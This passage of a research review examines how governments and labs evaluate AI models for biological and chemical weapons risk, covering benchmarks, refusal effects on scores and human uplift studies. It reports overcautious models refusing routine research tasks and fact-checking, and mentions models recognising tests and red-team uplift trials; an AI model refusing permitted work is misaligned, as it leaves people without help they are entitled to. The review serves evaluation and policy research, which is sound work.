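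The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The order does not mention biology, chemistry or nuclear weapons.

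This procedure settles several choices that remain open for CBRN. It names a domain, requires a common measurement, calls for a threshold and specifies who makes the decision. But because the benchmark is classified, the public cannot judge its quality. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch the agency's mistakes. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision, though it acknowledges that this would take extra time and money. The proposal seems workable because these centres already have cleared staff and secure facilities, and do not depend on AI developers for funding.

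The White House finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

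Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about White House briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. If that is right, a company could not be sure whether biological ability alone would bring its model under the framework. The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, which leaves a serious gap in CBRN coverage.

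Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models that were close to their final form. Testing near-final models would give more useful results, since SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused far fewer dangerous requests than a later one. Testers can run an automated benchmark within a 30-day window, but probably not a large uplift study. If the government copied this timetable for biology, it would probably have to rely on benchmarks and expert red teaming, or run its uplift studies on earlier models.

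Pressure to publish the framework grew in the autumn. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on a lawsuit against federal agencies and on criticism of the framework from the group Protect Democracy. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication *Lawfare*, that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order rules out compulsory licensing.

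### The restriction on Fable

In June 2026, within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable using export controls, which it had previously applied in AI mainly to chips and chipmaking equipment. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government, notes that neither the order nor the accompanying national security memorandum mentioned export controls. Neither document gave a task to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that administers them.

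The government therefore acted against a particular model outside the procedure it had just announced. It may have had good reasons to act quickly. But the order contains no rule connecting a test result to an export restriction, so other developers could not tell from it which results would lead to the same treatment. They also could not assume that going through the voluntary process would keep a model on the market abroad. A published protocol would have given both sides a result to argue about, while leaving the government its discretion.

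### Biological policy without a model test

The White House has issued biological policies since the order, but they mostly regulate laboratories and suppliers. A July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research applies when researchers plan to create or modify a dangerous biological agent, including one they first designed on a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy also sets up a group of officials from several agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. The policy does not create a capability test, though the monitoring could lead to one later.

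On 5 November the White House released a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, explains that organisations with federal life sciences funding must buy only from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the sequence. These duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. The policy could still reduce the risk from AI by making it harder for someone with a model's design for a dangerous agent to buy the materials, but it would not show a regulator how much the model itself had helped.

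A more direct counterpart to the cyber framework may be in development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) cites an August Politico report about a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. OpenAI had also recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. Neither the initiative nor the briefings have yet produced a public test of what models can do.

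### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, has published some results from its chemical and biological tests. In May 2024 it reported that several models could answer expert-level questions in these subjects about as well as people with PhD-level training. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that leading models gave better advice than PhD-level scientists on laboratory work that had gone wrong. The institute also found that models helped people without PhD-level training write workable laboratory protocols.

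These findings are good evidence that models improved quickly, and the tests of laboratory advice are closer to what an attacker would need than ordinary science questions are. But the institute keeps many of its questions private, so another laboratory cannot run the same test on a new model and compare the scores. Keeping them private prevents developers from training on the questions and avoids drawing attention to hazardous topics.

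In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The biological part used LAB-Bench, a public benchmark, which made it easy for others to repeat. However, LAB-Bench covers ordinary biological research and has no threshold for danger. CAISI still has an agreement with the British institute, according to NIST.

The unpublished American framework could complicate this cooperation. The executive order gives the US government access before "other trusted partners", and Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government would count as one. Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If British testers received a model only after the American review, they would have less time to test it before public release and might see a different version.

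### What ten governments agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together bodies from nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya, and from the European Union. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Members met companies and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025, then published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026 (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). Fuller guidance for third-party assessors followed in July.

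The July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives fairly detailed instructions for running an automated test. It says testers should decide what they want to measure before they start, run each question several times, and report the uncertainty in the result. They should keep full logs and record the exact model version, its settings and whether the safeguards were on. If an AI model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of its grades. Testers should also report any sign that the model being evaluated recognised the test.

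These records would resolve many arguments over conflicting CBRN results. If one assessor found a model much weaker than another did, the records would show whether the first had left the safeguards on or used a poorly configured copy, which outsiders now often have to guess.

The guidance also says that during elicitation, testers should never adjust their prompts on the questions used for the final score, because the prompts might end up suiting those particular questions. As a starting point, the network suggests exploring with two to five questions, using 70% to 80% of the whole set to improve the prompts, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test.

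For CBRN, this rule conflicts with the need for precise scores, because a benchmark with 100 questions would have only 20 to 30 left for the final test. If a model answered 60% of 25 questions correctly, the confidence interval for its generalised accuracy would extend about 19 points in each direction. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester could keep more questions for the final score or practise on a separate, harmless set. A CBRN protocol would still have to specify which compromise to make, because two testers with the same 100 questions could otherwise split them very differently.

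The network's guidance leaves out much of what CBRN testers do. It excludes red teaming, expert assessment, uplift studies, tests of safeguards, and agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to complete a long task by itself, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the simulated laboratory. It refers readers to other documents, including AI 800-2, for agentic tests and to suggestions from RAND for uplift studies.

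The guidance does not cover how to build a new evaluation either, so it offers little help to an assessor who cannot find a suitable CBRN benchmark. Publicly available benchmarks may be too easy for the best models. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results. Two assessors could follow every instruction, obtain the same score on the same questions, and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

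The network had good reasons to start with automated tests. They are cheap, new assessors are likely to run them first, and ten governments can discuss how to keep logs without revealing anything about weapons. The network may cover other methods later.

### Why there is no CBRN protocol

The simplest explanation for the lack of a standard protocol is that nobody with the authority to order one has publicly done so. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set the duties of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to NIST, they included developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helping industry write voluntary standards. Lutnick also told CAISI to lead evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, including biological and chemical ones, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan repeated the instruction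 to evaluate models. CAISI could fulfil all of these duties by publishing general advice and running its biological tests in private, which is largely what it has done.

NIST writes detailed test procedures when instructed to. The Congressional Research Service reports that the November policy on genetic material directs NIST to develop standards and "test and evaluation protocols" for screening. The executive order on hacking also gave agencies a deadline for a benchmark and a threshold. These examples suggest that the lack of a mandate matters more than any general reluctance to set standards in dangerous subjects. The comparison is imperfect because results in these two areas are easier to check. A screening system either flags a dangerous order or misses it, and a tester can often check automatically whether a model has broken into a computer. There is no similarly simple way to check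 whether a model has significantly helped someone make a weapon.

A shortage of specialists has probably contributed to the lack of direction. The White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer, but at times under President Trump it had nobody working on it full time. The Trump administration also closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and removed the staff of the White House pandemic office, which it revived when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. A White House official called the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety "clear and ongoing". The cuts affected people who coordinate policy, not necessarily those who test models, so they explain the lack of direction better than they explain any weakness in the tests.

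Agencies that work in secret also hold much of the relevant knowledge. CAISI is part of a civilian measurement agency, but Horizon notes that the Department of Energy's three weapons laboratories have deep CBRN expertise and classified facilities. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named the Energy Department as one possible place for evaluating CBRN risks. Moving the evaluations there could improve the tests, especially for nuclear and radiological weapons, which CAISI's presentation did not list. But it would probably make the tests even harder for outsiders to see.

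In June 2026, Horizon described CAISI's future as uncertain. The executive order gave NIST only a consulting role, and some reports suggested that evaluation work might move to the NSA. OpenAI and others in the industry argued for keeping the work at a civilian agency. While CAISI might lose its testing role, it is poorly placed to persuade developers and other agencies to adopt a long-term protocol.

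CAISI also depends on the companies it tests. They provide unreleased models by agreement, and the American order does not compel them to. This gives CAISI a reason to avoid publishing a threshold that the companies reject, particularly if crossing it would delay a product, although there is no public evidence that a company has threatened to withdraw over a proposed test. Legal duties could change this, and laws in Europe and some American states have begun to impose some.

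The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends that CAISI first rank biological risks by their outcomes, with pandemics at the top, then identify the capabilities that could lead to those outcomes, and only then develop evaluations. This order makes sense because a tester who starts with an available benchmark may end up measuring whatever is easy to score. It would also give a protocol a threat model and a reason for each task, which existing guidance leaves to individual testers.

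## What do benchmark scores show about CBRN danger?

Government guidance leaves testers to choose their own benchmarks, and many developers have chosen the same few. Epoch AI reviewed the biological evaluations of eight developers in June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, while xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing on whether they ran such tests. Shared benchmarks are the closest thing the field has to a common test, because anyone can compare two models on the same questions. But a high score is much harder to interpret than a low one, and the leading models now score high on most public benchmarks.

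### Four widely used benchmarks

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, tests whether a model knows facts that could help someone develop a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option questions, of which 1,520 are on biology, 412 on chemistry and the rest on cybersecurity. It has no nuclear or radiological section. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, Li, Pan and colleagues asked about knowledge that is close to the hazardous kind or that an attacker would need first. They also removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them to check the public set. Two models scored about the same on both, so the public set seems to be a fair substitute for more dangerous questions of the same type.

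Li and colleagues compared models with random guessing, which would score 25%, rather than with experts. At launch, GPT-4 scored 81.6% in biology and 59.7% in chemistry. The four open-weight models in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored 78% to 86% in biology and 65% to 77% in chemistry. Code World Model, a fairly small model that Meta built for programming, scored lowest in both. It nearly matched GPT-4 in biology, so a score of around 80% on the biology questions is no longer a sign of unusual ability.

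ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, is closer to practical work. Each question presents a laboratory protocol with a changed or missing step and a disappointing result, and the model has to choose the correction. In *LAB-Bench*, Rodriques (2024) announced the benchmark for FutureHouse, which wants to automate scientific research, and reported that most models did much worse than people. But OpenAI's o1-preview soon scored 81% on ProtocolQA, compared with 79% for human experts. In the 82-question version that Meta used, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so a two-point lead would mean little. By June 2025 Epoch AI considered LAB-Bench largely saturated, but the four open-weight models in Meta's report still scored below the experts, so ProtocolQA can still be informative about weaker models.

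BioLP-Bench, which Ivanov created in 2024, also includes a critical mistake in each protocol, but adds harmless changes that the model should ignore. The model answers in its own words and another model grades the answer. Experts scored 38% and o1-preview scored 36%. Meta's four open-weight models scored between 12.5% and 25%. They may be weaker at this work than o1-preview, but a stricter grader would also produce lower scores.

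It is strange that two such similar tests give such different scores. In a discussion of *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, one participant said the difference might mean that the tests don't measure what people think they do. Another replied that the experts also scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA, so the BioLP-Bench questions may just be harder. That explanation works if the two groups of experts were equally skilled, but BioLP-Bench's creator used graduate students to save money, while LAB-Bench used PhD-level scientists.

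The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, has 322 questions about practical problems in experiments with viruses, and many include images. The questions draw on know-how that people usually pick up in a laboratory rather than from papers. In the standard format, the model must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts. The experts' average is low partly because someone who judges four out of five statements correctly gets no credit for that question.

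In April 2026 an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT in tests by SecureBio, higher than every expert who had taken it. By November an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had reached about 61%. Epoch AI considers the VCT much more informative about real danger than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because it covers practical knowledge relevant to creating a virus.

### How a benchmark stops ruling out danger

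A benchmark is most useful when a model does badly on it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models could seriously help a novice make a weapon. On a well-chosen benchmark, 19 of those 20 might pass, along with 24 harmless models that can answer the same science questions. Only one of the 57 models that fail would be dangerous, so a failing score is very reassuring. Of the 43 that pass, 19 would be dangerous, so a pass is a reason to investigate further.

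Now suppose that models improve at general science until all 100 pass. A passing model then has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the same as before anyone ran the test, and there are no failing models to clear. The scores are still accurate, but they no longer help anyone tell the dangerous models from the harmless ones.

Evaluators disagree about when a benchmark is saturated. In its model report for Claude 4, Anthropic described the VCT as saturated because the model had passed the expert baseline. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines saturation for each question separately, counting a question as saturated once the three strongest reference models all answer it correctly on their first attempt.

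Epoch AI is right that the VCT could still distinguish between models, as the later rise to about 61% confirms. But Anthropic also had a point, because if a model already outperforms most virologists at troubleshooting, a troubleshooting test cannot show that it is too weak to help an attacker, even if its score is far from 100%. A benchmark can therefore still be useful for ranking models when it can no longer rule out danger.

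SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a related set of questions about especially worrying pathogens, may be getting less useful for comparing models with experts and with each other. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on the test. All of them beat the expert score of 31%, and the top five scored within one point of each other.

An average score can also hide important progress. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND used item response theory, which is closely related to the statistical model that NIST demonstrated. They found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information, but a harder group still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. For example, suppose a benchmark has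 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and a model already answers all the easy ones correctly. If it goes from 5 correct hard answers to 15, its overall score rises only from 85% to 95%, although its score on the hard questions has tripled.

A model can score near-perfectly on one protocol benchmark without having mastered protocols. *BioPRM* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a protocol contained an error. GPT-6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each caught about 75% of the flawed protocols, but they also wrongly flagged about 43% and 50% of the sound ones, respectively. ProtocolQA does not test this skill because its questions always involve something that has gone wrong, a hint that someone relying on a model in a laboratory would not have.

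Researchers have responded with harder tests. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) lists several, including a successor to ProtocolQA with free-form answers. SecureBio's World Class Bio has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of experts have. But harder tests make comparisons with humans less reliable. Rodriques found that many of the people hired to answer LAB-Bench's longest questions did not think them worth the time, so the human score may be too low. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* describes assessing models that exceed all human experts as a pressing problem.

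Meta largely avoided the question of what score is dangerous by comparing Code World Model with three other open-weight models. Code World Model roughly matched the experts on the VCT and on two similar tests from SecureBio, but the other models generally did as well or better, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk. This makes sense for a single release, since an attacker could already download a stronger model, but the same scores would look more worrying compared with the expert baseline.

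### From correct answers to laboratory work

Epoch AI describes two objections to using these scores as evidence of danger. Laboratory work depends partly on physical skill, which people learn by doing and written questions generally do not test. It also depends on equipment and facilities that are expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Even if a model can explain why an experiment failed, a beginner may not be able to fix it.

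Epoch AI accepts both objections but does not consider them decisive. Expert virologists do not seem to regard a lack of physical skill as a much greater obstacle than the others, and many people already have access to laboratories. Epoch AI concludes that existing evaluations do not provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but it thinks Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards as a precaution in May 2025.

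Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that assessments may create a false sense of security when they rely on inadequate benchmarks and on the difficulty of acquiring hands-on knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skills, though making an explosive is quite different from growing a virus.

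In Musheno's comparison with a ladder, a model adds only some of the missing rungs. As a rough illustration of how much the others matter, suppose an attack requires knowledge, materials and laboratory skill, and a model raises the chance of getting the knowledge right from 50% to 100%. A novice with a 10% chance of obtaining the materials and a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work would go from a 0.25% chance of success to 0.5%. The same model, with the same benchmark score, would take a trained team with a 90% chance at each of those steps from about 40% to 81%.

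Researchers therefore need much more than scores to estimate risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the literature on what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. It draws on notes about benchmarks, experiments with people, DNA order screening and developers' safety frameworks. This breadth is useful because a benchmark cannot show whether a supplier would stop an attacker's order or whether a model's safeguards would hold.

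Test developers also recognise the gap. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk "remains an open question", and they make it a priority for SecureBio's work in 2026. NTI and Concordia AI convene an international working group on biological evaluations, which distinguishes between tests of a model, a complete product, its safeguards and its effect on human performance. None of these directly measures biological risk, according to NTI (2026).

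### How test settings change a score

Two testers can get different scores from the same model and benchmark, partly because they allow different amounts of computing. Meta let every model write up to 65,536 tokens, or pieces of words, to avoid cutting its reasoning short. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. A tester who allowed less computing might honestly report that the same model is less capable.

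Scores also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. Meta averaged the results of repeated runs in biology, but in hacking it counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, the first method gives 20% and the second about 89%. Counting any success makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can quickly see which attempt worked. A novice with ten different answers to a biology question might be unable to identify the right one without doing the experiment.

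Access to tools can greatly affect benchmark scores. When FutureHouse launched LAB-Bench, the human participants could use any tools except AI chatbots, but the models had none. Meta later gave models a search tool containing all the papers behind one set of LAB-Bench questions, and they scored much higher. Testing models with search is more realistic in one way, since attackers can also search, but Meta warns that a good tool can hide differences between the models using it.

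The form of the questions also affects the score. Meta and the consultancy Frontier Design Group wrote a private test of the knowledge needed for laboratory work with dangerous biological agents. Models scored between 70% and 77% on questions with one correct answer, but between 29% and 42% on those with several. Scores published under the same benchmark name can also come from different tests. OpenAI has used its own open-ended version of ProtocolQA, and Meta ran only the 101 VCT questions that have no images.

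Models may also have seen the questions or the answers during training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many WMDP biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in models' training data, so a model could have memorised a fact without understanding it. FutureHouse kept 20% of LAB-Bench private to detect this. A model that scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones has probably learned some of the public ones.

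### How refusals hide ability

Refusals can make a more capable model look weaker. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the questions in a benchmark and answers 80% of the rest correctly. If the tester marks refusals as wrong, the model scores 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. A weaker model that answers everything and gets 60% right would appear more capable.

SecureBio also calculates scores that leave out the refused questions, which would give the stronger model 80%. This is usually a better estimate of ability, but it assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. The tester knows only that the true score is between 56%, if the model would have got all the refused questions wrong, and 86%, if it would have got them all right.

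The assumption is doubtful because models do not refuse at random. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that overcautious models mostly refused harmless questions close to dangerous subjects. The missing answers may therefore be the ones a tester most wants to see. In SecureBio's April 2026 results for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. It did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but these are too small a part of the test to support a firm comparison.

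Deciding what counts as a refusal can also be hard. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task, offered a safer alternative and then supplied much of what the original task required. On one protein design task, every run contained a refusal, but the model still scored above zero. If a tester discards every run that contains a refusal, the result leaves out help that a user would have received.

Refusal rates vary widely, even for legitimate work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine work at least as often as hazardous work. Nearly every model also refused when Turner tried to use AI agents to check facts in the review,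 so Turner eventually did the checking by hand.

Testing a helpful-only model avoids most of these difficulties. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off the external content filters, but the model's own refusals remained. When a tester cannot get a helpful-only model, the fairest approach is to report the refusal rate and two scores, one that counts refusals as wrong answers and one that excludes them.

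### The Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several biology benchmarks into one number. The benchmarks cover tasks ranging from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines. SecureBio runs the tests with identical configurations so that differences in method do not distort comparisons between models. It publishes the index on a dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years of models.

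The index uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. Like NIST's statistical model, it estimates each model's ability, *C*, together with difficulty, *D*, but it measures the difficulty of whole benchmarks rather than single questions. It also gives each benchmark a slope, *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), and the method finds the values that best fit all the results. The index can therefore compare two models that took different benchmarks, provided other models' results link those benchmarks.

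The formula also shows why the index needs hard benchmarks. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability is 3 units above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 95%. One more unit of ability raises this only to about 98%. On a benchmark 3 units harder, the same improvement would raise the score from 50% to about 73%, which is much easier to detect.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a clear rise in the index across successive generations of models, even though SecureBio counts refusals against the models. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards that make them refuse risky tasks. A fall in the index may therefore reflect stronger safeguards rather than weaker ability, so a regulator would also need to see the refusal rates.

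A reader commenting on SecureBio's article raises the main objection. Biological weapons require messy physical work, and the reader asks how anyone could prove that a model with a higher index score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, rather than just being better at structured tests. The index alone cannot prove this. Its units do not correspond to a number of successful experiments or potential attackers, and evaluators would need experiments with people to connect scores to danger.

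But a common benchmark can still track change over time. SecureBio argues that when testers use the same evaluation and configuration, a score means the same thing across models. If the index rises sharply between two models, evaluators know where to direct slower and more expensive tests, even if they do not yet know how much the danger has increased. Li and colleagues suggested a similar use for WMDP, in which experts would look more closely at models that score above a chosen level. This seems the best use of the index, and it does not require anyone to claim that models become dangerous at a particular score. It would work only for biology, however, because the index does not cover radiological or nuclear weapons.

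## Why do human uplift studies reach results that cannot be compared?

Benchmarks don't measure whether people can use a model's knowledge to improve their own work, so researchers test this directly in uplift studies. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of CBRN subjects alongside their own. The results range from no detectable effect to a fourfold improvement. Models have improved greatly since the oldest of these studies, but that explains only part of the range. Two studies that used many of the same models in 2025 reached very different conclusions.

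### The first controlled studies

In an uplift study, a control group attempts a task with ordinary sources such as web search, while another group also has an AI model. Random assignment should roughly even out differences in talent and background, and experts or laboratory staff score the work without knowing which group produced it. Otherwise, a grader who expects the model to help might mark its users more generously. Participants, however, know whether they have the model, which could affect how hard they try.

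Researchers usually report the difference between the groups and a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

RAND ran one of the first controlled studies of this kind, randomly assigning 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a model. According to Gupta and colleagues, the study found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). It therefore gave no good evidence that the models helped, but only weak evidence that they did not. Even with the teams split as evenly as possible, a study of this size can reliably detect only a gap of about one and a half standard deviations, which would mean that the average team with a model beat about 93% of the teams without one. The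 study used models from summer 2023, so its finding is now mostly of historical interest.

Developers then ran their own studies. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In 2025, Anthropic compared groups of eight to ten people and reported an uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. That was a reasonable precaution, but in groups this small, one or two unusually able people can change the ratio considerably.

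### Two trials in real laboratories

All those studies of planning leave out the physical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which ten people attempted a common but complex laboratory procedure. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. The group with the model tended to do better, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The paper concludes that watching people work with a model is useful for more than testing a hypothesis.

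Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a much larger trial with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025 and attempted five tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The control group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, but the only laboratory training covered safety.

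The researchers had announced in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed three core tasks. Five people in the control group (6.6%) and four in the group with models (5.2%) did so (p = 0.76).

The models looked more useful on other measures. In one of the core tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, but the p-value of 0.059 was just too high for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who had attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the p-value fell to 0.025. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

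Someone could therefore cite this trial as evidence of no uplift, of uplift in one task or of modest uplift overall. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a short summary for general readers, reports both the lack of a significant advantage on the core tasks and "a positive trend". The main measure deserves the most weight because the researchers chose it before they saw the data, and if a trial has enough other measures, at least one will usually look favourable. But only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so even the main measure provides very little evidence.

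The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. The respondents' forecasts of 12% and 27% were closer to the real figures but still much too high. Hong and colleagues later calculated that, with so few successes, even if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect.

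Some people took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice. Others thought the models were not good enough yet. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) investigated using the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on a task that began with choosing the right materials from a list, which people could do entirely at a computer.

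The trial's original records counted 56 of the 77 people with models as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the trial's low uplift to bad advice from the models, and they found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

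This is good evidence that a lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. It does not show how large the uplift would be with newer models, because the counts cover only people who had AI help. The 29 who made the right choices may also have been more capable than the rest. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. Active Site's results partly support this claim, since more than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model. But very few people in either group completed the harder tasks.

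### Why a computer-based study found much more uplift

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of biology questions and computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

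Active Site's trial used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the different results are probably due more to the tasks than to the models. Many of the questions came from benchmarks on which models already do well by themselves, and the models alone often scored higher than the people who used them. A participant could do well by passing on a model's good answer, while someone in Active Site's laboratory had to understand the answer, carry it out and notice if something went wrong.

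A ratio such as 4.16 can also be hard to interpret without the starting point. A rise from 5% to about 21% and a rise from 20% to about 83% are both 4.16-fold improvements, but the second would probably matter much more. Active Site's main measure was also a success rate, but Amazon's researchers measured points on a scale. Nobody can convert the three results into a common unit without the underlying scores.

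### Amazon's study of all four domains

Gupta and colleagues' study, the largest in their list with 527 participants, applied the same rule to all four domains. In each domain, the researchers divided participants into three groups. One group wrote an attack plan in a six-hour session with web search but no model, and another wrote a plan with the model from the start. The crossover group wrote a plan without the model on the first day, then spent four hours revising it with the model on the second.

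This design produces two measures. Generative uplift is the difference between plans people wrote from scratch with the model and all the first-day plans people wrote without it. Revisionist uplift is the difference between the crossover group's original plans and its revised ones. The researchers separated the two because a model could be good at starting a plan but poor at improving one. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the revisionist improvement could come from having four more hours to work.

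Sixty-seven experts scored the plans. Technical experts rated the accuracy, completeness and likely success of each stage, while specialists in terrorism and organised crime rated practical matters such as the risk of getting caught. The study's rule required a significant gain of at least 10% of the scale in both kinds of uplift. The researchers applied the rule to each score separately, after correcting for multiple tests, and a single qualifying score was enough.

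The researchers also set supporting tests. In one, a domain passed if experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in at least 10% of cases. Another compared the experts' estimates of success with the historical success rate of real plots. The table shows how the verdict changed from test to test.

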